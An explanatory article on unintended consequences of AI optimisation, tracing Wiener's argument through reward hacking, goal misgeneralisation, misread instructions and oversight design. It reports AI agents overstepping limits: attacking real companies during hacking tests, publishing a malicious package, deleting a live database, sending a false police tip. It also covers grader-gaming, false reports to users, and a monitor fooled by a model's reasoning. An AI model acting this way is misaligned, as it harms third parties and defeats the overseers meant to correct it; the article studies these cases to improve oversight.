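# Unintended consequences of AI optimisation: misread instructions, harm faster than people can react, and the design of oversight

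## The problem: a wrong purpose carried out too fast to correct

Unintended consequences of AI optimisation are harms that an AI system causes by successfully pursuing an objective that differs from what people wanted. A system's *objective* is whatever people have actually built, trained or told it to achieve. These harms are hardest to contain when the system works faster than anyone can follow. Wrong objectives and excessive speed are old topics in the theory of automation, but they have become everyday problems since companies began to run AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions of their own, such as running commands or filling in forms. An agent usually acts on a bad decision straight away, while a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

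### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science* in May 1960, is the classic statement of the problem. It attacked the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere with it or change its course. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

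His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It adjusted its strategy using the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat its programmer. A designer can therefore write a program and still fail to foresee what it will do. Wiener granted that people may eventually work out why such a machine acts as it does, but they may not do so before it has finished. Their criticism then "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react.

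An off switch helps only if the person holding it knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot feel their body's position.

Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns before his master returns. The broom does exactly what the boy asked, but he never asked it to stop when the tub was full. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. His other main example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might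 win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in 1963, that magic in such tales grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected automation to be just as literal. In 1960 he had advised that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, because its action is too fast and irrevocable, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

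Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener described, replied in *Science* that September. He objected that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". That was a reasonable verdict on the computers of the time, which, as Samuel noted, were used mainly to store and process information.

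Samuel was right that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on their having one. The danger he describes comes from "subsidiary intentions", the intermediate steps that a system works out for itself and that nobody has checked. Specialists still disagree over whether AI has goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, records the objection that AI has no goals of its own. Another comment in the study responds with a social media anecdote about a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database. The agent was presumably working through a checklist it had drawn up to serve a larger human goal, such as moving the data to a new system, and the commenter called that "pursuing a goal". This sense of the word is enough for someone who has to oversee the agent.

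### Two conditions that must hold together

Wiener's argument has two separable parts. There must be a gap between the objective and what people meant, and the response time must be longer than the time the harm takes. Response time is the time to notice a problem, plus the time to decide what to do, plus the time for the stop to take effect:

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}} > T_{\text{harm}}$$

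Here $T_{\text{harm}}$ runs from the first wrong action to the moment when nobody can undo the damage at a tolerable cost.

Harm usually requires both a wrong purpose and action too fast for people to correct, and an invented case shows why. A firm's shared drive is full, so the office manager tells an AI agent to clear space. She wants to keep every file that anyone needs. In this office, people take about three days to notice a missing file and complain.

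| | Files go to a recycle bin for 30 days | Deletion is permanent and takes four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **The manager names one folder of temporary files, all of them disposable** | The agent empties the folder. Nobody misses anything, and anyone who did could get it back. | The agent empties the folder before anyone could have stopped it. Nobody had a reason to. |
| **The manager asks only for 200 gigabytes of space** | The agent removes the oldest files, signed contracts among them. A colleague misses one on the third day, and the manager restores them all. | The agent removes the oldest files, signed contracts among them. On the third day a colleague finds that they no longer exist. |

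Most delegation between people fits the lower left cell. Instructions are often loose, and someone asks a question or corrects the mistake. Car airbags are a familiar example of the upper right cell. An airbag inflates far sooner than anyone could approve it, and drivers accept this because engineers have spent years matching the trigger to real crashes.

Neither cell is entirely safe. The upper right one depends on the manager being right about every file in the folder, since she will get no chance to find out otherwise, and the lower left one depends on somebody looking. Wiener illustrates the second problem with a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The overproduction took half a year and one agent's deletion of a database took nine seconds, but in both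 cases the harm was complete before the correction came.

### How an objective comes apart from what people meant

Few things people want are easy to measure, so designers usually rely on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a test score or a customer rating. The standard example of how this can fail is an imaginary office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by switching off its own vision. Scoring well on an objective in a way the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

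The same robot can cause a *side effect*, a change to the world that its objective neither rewards nor penalises. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. It will probably knock over the vase. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no value to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task outweighs a large disruption elsewhere. The designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but they cannot list every object the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves and a disturbance tends to undo that.

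Researchers can now count side effects in working agents. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 16 models on everyday personal tasks, such as changing the password of a payment account, across nine simulated apps. One grader checked whether the agent had completed the task, and another looked for damage, including irreversible effects outside the task's scope and changes in apps that the task did not require. An agent could therefore complete its task and still fail the damage check. The agents had technical access to every app, so only the user's request indicated which apps were out of bounds.

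How often a system finds such routes depends on *optimisation pressure*, or how hard it searches for ways to raise its objective. A stronger search is more likely to go beyond the obvious methods, which are mostly the ones people had in mind, and find strange ones. This is one reason a measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on agents that write software, describes a program that never stores the values its clients send. A human expert would probably reject it whatever its benchmark score, because the expert knows things about the software's purpose that the specification leaves out. An agent optimising the score may well keep it, without any deception, and agents try out variants orders of magnitude faster than people do. The two conditions are therefore not fully independent. Speed leaves less time for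 correction and also allows more search, which makes a gap in the objective more likely to matter.

### Objectives set in words and objectives set by training

A user's request sets an objective for an agent in words, but the developer has already set another through training. In *reinforcement learning*, a grader (a person or, more often, a program) scores the model's outputs, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model ends up with whatever tendencies raised its score, even if no one could have described them.

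Training can go wrong even when no instruction is badly worded. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In *goal misspecification*, the reward is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wanted. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations. The best-known case of goal misgeneralisation is a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. It kept running right when the designers moved the coin.

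The two kinds of objective can also conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one transcript, which they chose because it was striking, a user asks for an odd number, but attached data shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model ignores the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

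Their main experiment was more systematic. They trained two copies of the same saved version on invented documents about how OpenAI grades its models. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the roles. Both copies then faced the same coding task, which they could complete only by breaking the same promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The wider gap in the later version suggests that the training itself made the model more responsive to its grader. The percentages do not carry over to the models that people use, because the tested versions were not finished products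 and the size of the trend varied between tests. The results do show that a model can break an explicit promise to pursue an objective set by training.

Whoever runs the agent can reread an instruction, see what is missing and add it within a minute. A fault from training doesn't show in the instruction, and a company that rents the model usually can't retrain it. The fault can also stay hidden while the model behaves well, because a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

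### What lies outside the problem

A person who uses an AI system to commit fraud has a bad purpose, which the system may carry out faithfully. This is misuse, and it calls for different defences from those against unintended consequences. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse from *misalignment*, where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and from *mistakes*, where the system does not know that harm will follow. Unintended consequences of optimisation can be either misalignment or mistakes. The paper rates severe harm from mistakes as much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Knowing whether the cause was misalignment or a mistake matters a good deal for later repairs, but an overseer can rarely tell which one is occurring while the agent is running, and the damage is the same in either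 case.

Plain software faults also fall outside this problem. A payroll program that underpays everyone because of a typing error is not searching for ways to achieve a goal, and a programmer who finds the error can remove it. Some of these faults are still useful for studying speed. If a bug makes a trading program send thousands of wrong orders, its owners have to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the program, and those three delays add up in the same way whatever caused the first wrong order. Such cases are evidence only about the second condition, not about how to choose an objective.

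### Keeping a person in the feedback

Wiener observed that people mostly get what they want by comparing results along the way with what they expected, and turning back if the two differ. The danger grows when that comparison happens inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over.

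The usual modern safeguard is a *human in the loop*, which means a person must approve an action before it happens. This closes the time gap by making the machine wait, but it sacrifices much of the machine's speed. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence at dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply would use up the time she hoped to save, but if she only reviews the general pattern occasionally, she learns that the agent has leaked a confidence after the fact. Stopping or reversing the agent may not help her then, since, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, kill switches and rollbacks can fail where an action is irreversible.

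Baum and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight has to happen before the agent starts. The professor sets rules, limits and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her, and she revises them after inspecting what it did. This is probably the best use of a slow overseer's time, but rules written in advance also state what somebody wants, and they can leave things out just as the request did. Wiener had seen this problem in the "failsafe" devices of his day, which he thought useful against a danger that engineers already understood but of very little value against one that nobody had recognised.

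## Giving the instruction: how AI systems misread what people ask

Oversight usually begins with telling the system what to do, and almost every instruction leaves something out. An *underspecified instruction* omits something the person would have insisted on if asked. Colleagues can handle such gaps because they know the workplace and can check with each other. An AI agent has been trained on far more text than any colleague has read, but it often lacks information about its situation, such as who owns a file, whether a website is real or what its user promised somebody last week. It guesses at what is missing, and better wording prevents only some of the bad guesses.

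### A list of prohibitions leaves a gap

During an automated test late on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, made up a tip about an unsolved homicide and sent it to the Philadelphia police online. The tip described a sighting of someone "matching the description" near a street mentioned on the police web page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on the company's own disclosure.

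Anthropic asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. It barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The model submitted a form with the name and contact fields empty, which fits the ban on giving out personal data. Anthropic thinks the model was probably just producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

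The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But the company did not discover the tip until September 28, and the police did not learn of it until October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the department's reply that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

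Most people would have read Anthropic's list as examples of a broader rule against bothering the outside world. One could also argue that a false murder tip is destructive, in which case the list covered it and the model misjudged what the word meant. Either way, whoever writes a list of prohibitions has to foresee every harmful possibility, and here nobody could know which pages would come up.

The alternative is to list what the agent may do. For example, it may read any page and fill in any form, but never press the button that sends it. If this list omits a harmless action, the agent stops there and leaves some useful work undone. Omitting a harmful action from a list of prohibitions could let the agent do damage, so permissions are the better choice when an agent can reach strangers. Prohibitions are quicker to write and interrupt the work less, which makes them reasonable in a setting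 the author knows thoroughly, such as a folder of her own drafts. An agent can fail to follow either kind of list. Fortune reports another case in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

### The system misjudges where it is

The right response to an instruction can depend on whether the situation is real. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, a standard test of hacking ability, a model must break into an imaginary organisation's computers and retrieve hidden data. Doing the same to a real organisation is a crime. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records of past tests and found four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during such exercises.

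Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

In the incident that did the most direct damage, Claude Opus 4.7 could not get the flag from its intended target, so it looked for anything else belonging to the imaginary company. It found a real company with a nearly identical name. It noted in its written reasoning that the website and its users were real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted an account. The model made the same mistake about the same company in four separate runs of the test.

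Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programs get their components. It expected the imaginary company to install the package, but fifteen real systems did, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged.

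An unreleased research model lost contact with its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It ran some experiments, concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet, and broke into a neighbouring company's systems. It stopped after recognising the company's name. The last incident, which came to light only in August, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it attacked a stranger's machine.

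### How Anthropic tested the misreading

In July, Anthropic described the incidents it knew of at the time as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the match between what a model tends to do and what people intend. This was a natural reading because people had given the models false information, and in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, the models kept describing the internet as simulated.

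By September Anthropic had dropped this account. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the behaviour to *biased reasoning*, which meant reading the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, which meant persisting with the task even when this could do harm.

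Which of these accounts is right affects what the overseer should do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps only trying to make the program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough, but a model that was deliberately subverting oversight would work around the filter. Anthropic found no sign of deliberate subversion in its four incidents, but a model that explains away evidence is not just misinformed, since correcting its information may not stop it.

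To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the system was real, the researchers took the output of each command it ran during the incident and showed each one, without the surrounding record, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original, which ignored the matter in 27% of its actions. But the lack of a question cannot explain the remaining 72%, in which the original described the output as part of a simulation.

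The researchers also used *resampling*, which meant restarting a model from a chosen point in the record, changing some of the evidence it saw, and watching whether its behaviour changed. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. The share in which it took the original route dropped to 0% only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, the model looked for some simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

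Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified reruns. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old barely changed this (67%), as expected for a model that had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A message from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. An overseer who had only improved the description of the environment would therefore not have stopped Opus 4.7, because its mistake was about permission.

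For a broader comparison, the researchers built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs respectively. Another AI system was steering the test towards bad behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. The newer models also took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The finding that Mythos 5 behaved worst is more reliable than any single percentage.

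Another test supports the change of diagnosis. In a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain those actions.

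The bias also affected oversight. One of Anthropic's monitors (software that flags suspicious actions by a model) would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

### An instruction fades during a long run

An agent can understand an instruction and still break it hours later. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, along with records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company said it would automatically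 keep test databases separate from live ones.

In the Replit case the instruction was still there and something overrode it. An instruction can also be lost. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run reaches that limit, the software typically replaces the older text with a summary, which is called *compaction*. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, was using an agent on OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate a person's computer and accounts. She asked the agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. By her account this had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the summary left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails. Messages she sent from her phone did not stop it, so she ran to the computer.

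Both stories rely largely on the users' posts, and neither shows how often such things happen. Anthropic researchers measured a related effect by restarting Mythos 5 near points where it had taken harmful actions and inserting a user message that limited the scope to systems explicitly named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without the message. The researchers call this a momentum effect, and they saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

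These reruns began when the model was already misbehaving, so the decline may be less steep in an ordinary task. Still, a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, and the original incident ran to nearly 1,900 actions. An instruction given at the start of a long run is probably a weak control by the end, however it is worded.

Compaction can also change a model's understanding of its situation. Researchers paused the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect the real world. The share of answers in which it acknowledged this fell to near zero after one compaction, then rose to about 40% after the next. Compaction is therefore a sensible time for an overseer to check what the agent still understands its instructions to be.

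### The system guesses instead of asking

Sometimes an agent notices a gap in its instructions and guesses anyway. During its training, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket but could not find a payment card assigned to it, though it had access to a colleague's. In its reasoning, it noted that using another person's card without clear authorisation might be financial misuse, but it went ahead because this was "a sandbox anyway", an isolated test environment. It was indeed in a sandbox, and the colleague did not exist. Anthropic is concerned about the habit because a model may not always be able to tell a sandbox from a real office.

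Training can make this habit stronger or weaker. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included early exercises in which the task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The other left out these exercises and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. Because the versions differed in two ways, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of penalising questions. But it does show the commercial pressure against asking them, since people dislike an assistant that keeps asking and rarely see the harm from a wrong guess while they are trying it out.

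### When a question is worth its cost

The *off-switch game*, a mathematical model from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), can be used to decide when an agent should ask a person before acting. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. It does not know $U$, but it has probabilities for its possible values. The robot can act at once, do nothing (which is worth 0), or ask the person, who knows $U$ and will allow the action if $U$ is positive and stop it otherwise.

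Acting at once is worth the average value of the action, $E[U]$. Asking is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, because the person's veto turns every negative outcome into zero. The maximum of $U$ and 0 is never lower than either of them, so

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0).$$

If asking is free, it is never worse than acting or doing nothing. Suppose an agent is 90% sure it has understood a request. The action is worth 10 if it has and −50 if it hasn't.

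| | Probability | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has understood | 0.9 | +10 | +10 (the person approves) |
| The agent has misunderstood | 0.1 | −50 | 0 (the person refuses) |
| **Average value** | | **4** | **9** |

Asking is worth 5 more than acting, so it pays whenever the question costs less than 5 in time and annoyance. The 5 is simply the possible damage multiplied by its probability, 0.1 × 50. This holds whenever acting is better than doing nothing:

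$$E[\max(U,0)] - E[U] = E[\max(-U,0)].$$

How much the agent gains by asking first does not depend on the size of the benefit, so a very valuable task gives it no extra reason to skip the question, unless the delay itself does more harm. If the chance of a misunderstanding were one in a thousand, a question would be worth only 0.05, and an agent that asked anyway would be a nuisance. Asking can also make a task worth delegating when it would otherwise be too dangerous. If the damage were 200 instead of 50, acting without asking would be worth −11, so an agent that couldn't ask should do nothing. If it could ask, the task would again be worth 9.

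The model depends on three assumptions, all of which can fail. The first is that the person knows the right answer. If she approves a fraction $q$ of bad actions, the benefit of asking in the example shrinks from 5 to $5(1-q)$. Someone who must approve many mostly harmless actions becomes less attentive, which is called approval fatigue, and eventually approves everything, so the benefit disappears. The other two assumptions are that she answers before the chance to act has passed and that doing nothing is harmless. An agent that pauses halfway through moving a database may do damage by waiting.

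A more serious difficulty is that the agent supplies the probabilities. If it is certain it has understood, it will estimate the value of asking as zero. When researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 run and asked for the chance that its target was real, the model put it at 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it revised the figure to 1 or 2% at most. With the damage of 50 from the example, a question is worth 2.5 at the first figure and no more than 1 at the second, so a model could justify not asking merely by lowering its estimate. Opus 4.7 was inconsistent in a different way. When asked what the company's system was, it gave on average a 25% probability that the system belonged to an unrelated real business. It acted even though, with the payoffs in the table, acting would be worth −5 at that probability.

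Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes a related objection, using formal examples to show that a robot can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if its programmers make a mistake in specifying which values the person might have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has objected that the incentive disappears even without a mistake, because a system that has learned everything it can about people's values gains nothing more from deferring to them. The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to maximise $U$, the value to the person, which nobody can guarantee of a model whose training rewarded something else.

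These objections are reasons not to leave the calculation to the agent, but they matter much less when a person uses it to write the instruction. The office manager with a full shared drive can estimate that a wrongly deleted contract would mean a week's work for her and that answering a question would take a minute. She can then tell the agent to ask before it deletes anything outside one folder, however confident it is.

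### What an omission means

An agent that cannot ask has to infer what the instruction leaves out. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the stated objective as evidence about the intended one. Because the designers wrote the objective with certain situations in mind, it probably leads to good behaviour in those situations but gives little evidence of what they want in others.

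"Inverse Reward Design" describes a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. Its designers choose rewards that produce sensible routes on this terrain, but the robot then goes somewhere that also has lava, which they never thought about. If it takes the rewards literally, it treats lava as neutral and may drive through it. With inverse reward design, the robot instead considers which true preferences could have led a reasonable designer to write these rewards for a world without lava. A designer who wanted to avoid lava could have written the same rewards as one who was indifferent to it, so the robot remains uncertain. If it also plans cautiously, giving weight to the bad possibilities, it goes around the lava.

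In symbols, let $r$ be a possible true objective, $\tilde r$ the one the designer wrote and $M$ the situation she had in mind. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r \mid \tilde r, M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde r \mid r, M)\,P(r),$$

where the middle term is high if an agent pursuing $\tilde r$ in $M$ would have done well by $r$.

The same reasoning applies to a missing prohibition. Take an agent with no idea whether the author of its instructions would forbid it to send an invented police tip, so that it starts at 50%. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the author thought of such forms at all, and that she would certainly have listed them if she had thought of them and objected. An author who objects then leaves them out 80% of the time, and one who doesn't object always does. After seeing no mention of forms, the agent should put the chance that she objects at

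$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%.$$

The agent has learned almost nothing from the omission. If the author had been 95% likely to think of such forms, the figure would fall to about 5%, and the agent could reasonably take the omission as permission. An instruction written for one setting therefore becomes unreliable in a new one, even if every word still applies.

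Current language models do not run this calculation explicitly, and the full version is hard to compute outside small problems. It also starts from a list of possible true objectives, so it can never identify a concern missing from that list. Inferring the intention behind an instruction can also mislead. Opus 4.7 was doing something similar when it supposed that the organisers had arranged for a real company to take part. The robot in the lava example holds back because it adds caution to its inference, and an agent that infers intentions without that caution may only find better excuses for its actions.

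### Do agents notice what is missing?

Researchers have tested separately whether models notice that information is missing and whether they ask a useful question about it. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact and had them choose which question to ask. The best models did well on school-style arithmetic but picked the right question only 40 to 50% of the time in logic and planning problems. They often failed even when they could solve the same problem with the fact supplied, which suggests that solving a problem and identifying what information it lacks are different skills.

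Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied agents that repair software. They removed important details from real bug reports, gave the agents the incomplete versions, and let them question a simulated user who had the full report. The answers raised the agents' success rate by as much as 74% compared with having to guess. But the models struggled to tell complete reports from incomplete ones, and by default they seldom asked questions. Today's agents are much more capable than the models in either study, so the percentages are out of date.

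The tendency to press on has lasted longer. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the Opus 4.7 incident, questions about who owned the target or whether the model had permission appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. Changing the instructions helped with the unreleased research model. The researchers told it that if a fault in the environment made success impossible, it could end the task with a command, without penalty, provided it gave a valid reason. When restarted from the point where its target went down, it gave up within four turns every time. When restarted from the later point where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns. A good deal of what looks like determination may come from having no acceptable way to stop, though the exit clearly worked better before the model had put effort into an alternative.

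### Writing and testing an instruction

The office manager who asked for 200 gigabytes of space could write this instead:

> Delete files only in the folder called Temp. If you think other files are disposable, list them for me and leave them where they are. If this does not free 200 gigabytes, stop and tell me how much you freed. That is an acceptable result.

The new version names the place where the agent may act, so an overlooked folder is off limits by default. It also gives the agent something useful to do when it is unsure, and allows it to fall short of the goal. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope, and that telling them truthfully about the internet connection might have changed how they behaved. If an instruction describes the agent's surroundings, someone has to check that the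 description is correct.

For a long run, the person should set up the software to repeat the few most important rules just before any risky step, and to keep them outside the part of the record that compaction summarises. The person should also test that the command for abandoning a task works, because the early Opus 4.6 used its command correctly and nothing happened.

The wording of a question can also change an agent's answer. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not have permission. An overseer should therefore ask an agent to name the source of its permission before the work starts. A short statement of what the agent plans to access or change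 is also useful, because a misreading often shows up there first, as an account or folder that nobody mentioned.

A trial should include the conditions that cause misreadings. Using copies of the data, the tester can make the task impossible within the rules, leave out a fact the agent needs, or put a forbidden shortcut in plain view. The trial should also be about as long as the real job, since Yue's practice inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that caused her trouble. Warning signs in the agent's reasoning include claiming that something is technically allowed and restating the task in broader terms. A clean explanation is weaker evidence of safety, since Mythos 5 gave plausible reasons throughout.

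One good run is weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves. In July Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that its most recent model had stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When the researchers later replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. A small number of trials can also miss rare failures. An agent that breaks a rule in 5.5% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of completing 20 trials without a violation. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), so 30 clean trials are compatible with a 10% failure rate. That may be good enough for an agent that drafts letters, but if an agent can delete the only copy of something, hardly anybody will run enough trials to justify relying on the instruction as the main protection.

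## Choosing what to optimise: why a good measure turns bad under pressure

Whoever gives an agent a task usually also chooses how to measure success, and that choice can go wrong even when the instruction is complete. The measure is nearly always a proxy for the real goal. It often works well in ordinary conditions, which is why people choose it, but problems arise when a system searches hard for ways to raise it.

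In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once somebody tries to use it "for control purposes". The better-known version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with exams. Marks normally reflect how much a student knows, but a student under enough pressure may cheat, which raises the marks without adding to what the student knows.

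In the classic AI example, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Human players reach more targets by continuing to race, so their score rises as they progress. The agent instead went round in circles, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It got a high score without ever completing the course, which is why *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites it as a case of a badly specified reward.

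### Disappointment and reversal

A proxy can fail mildly or badly, and the mild kind is mostly noise. Suppose an answer has a true quality $X$, and the proxy reports $\hat X = X + Z$, where $Z$ is random error unrelated to quality. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the expected true quality of an answer with score $\hat x$ is

$$E[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

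If the error in a score varies as much as the true quality does, an answer that scores 4 points above the mean is on average only 2 points better than the mean, because picking the top scorer partly means picking the luckiest. A higher score still predicts a better answer, so harder selection keeps improving quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that noise like this can't make true quality fall.

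A fall in actual quality requires a further cause, usually that the search reaches cases unlike those on which people checked the proxy. In a set of ordinary answers, the longer ones may well be better, so a model trained to imitate human ratings learns to score longer answers higher. A system optimising that score then writes extremely long answers, for which length no longer indicates quality. OpenAI has seen this happen, and Gao and colleagues thought it explained most of the decline in their own experiments.

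The system may also manipulate the measure on purpose. Gao and colleagues did not study this because their models were too weak to do it, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

### When an omission ends in loss

Designers often leave out something they value because it is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this must end badly. In one example, a system chooses what people see on a social platform. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the objective. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four values to total at most 100.

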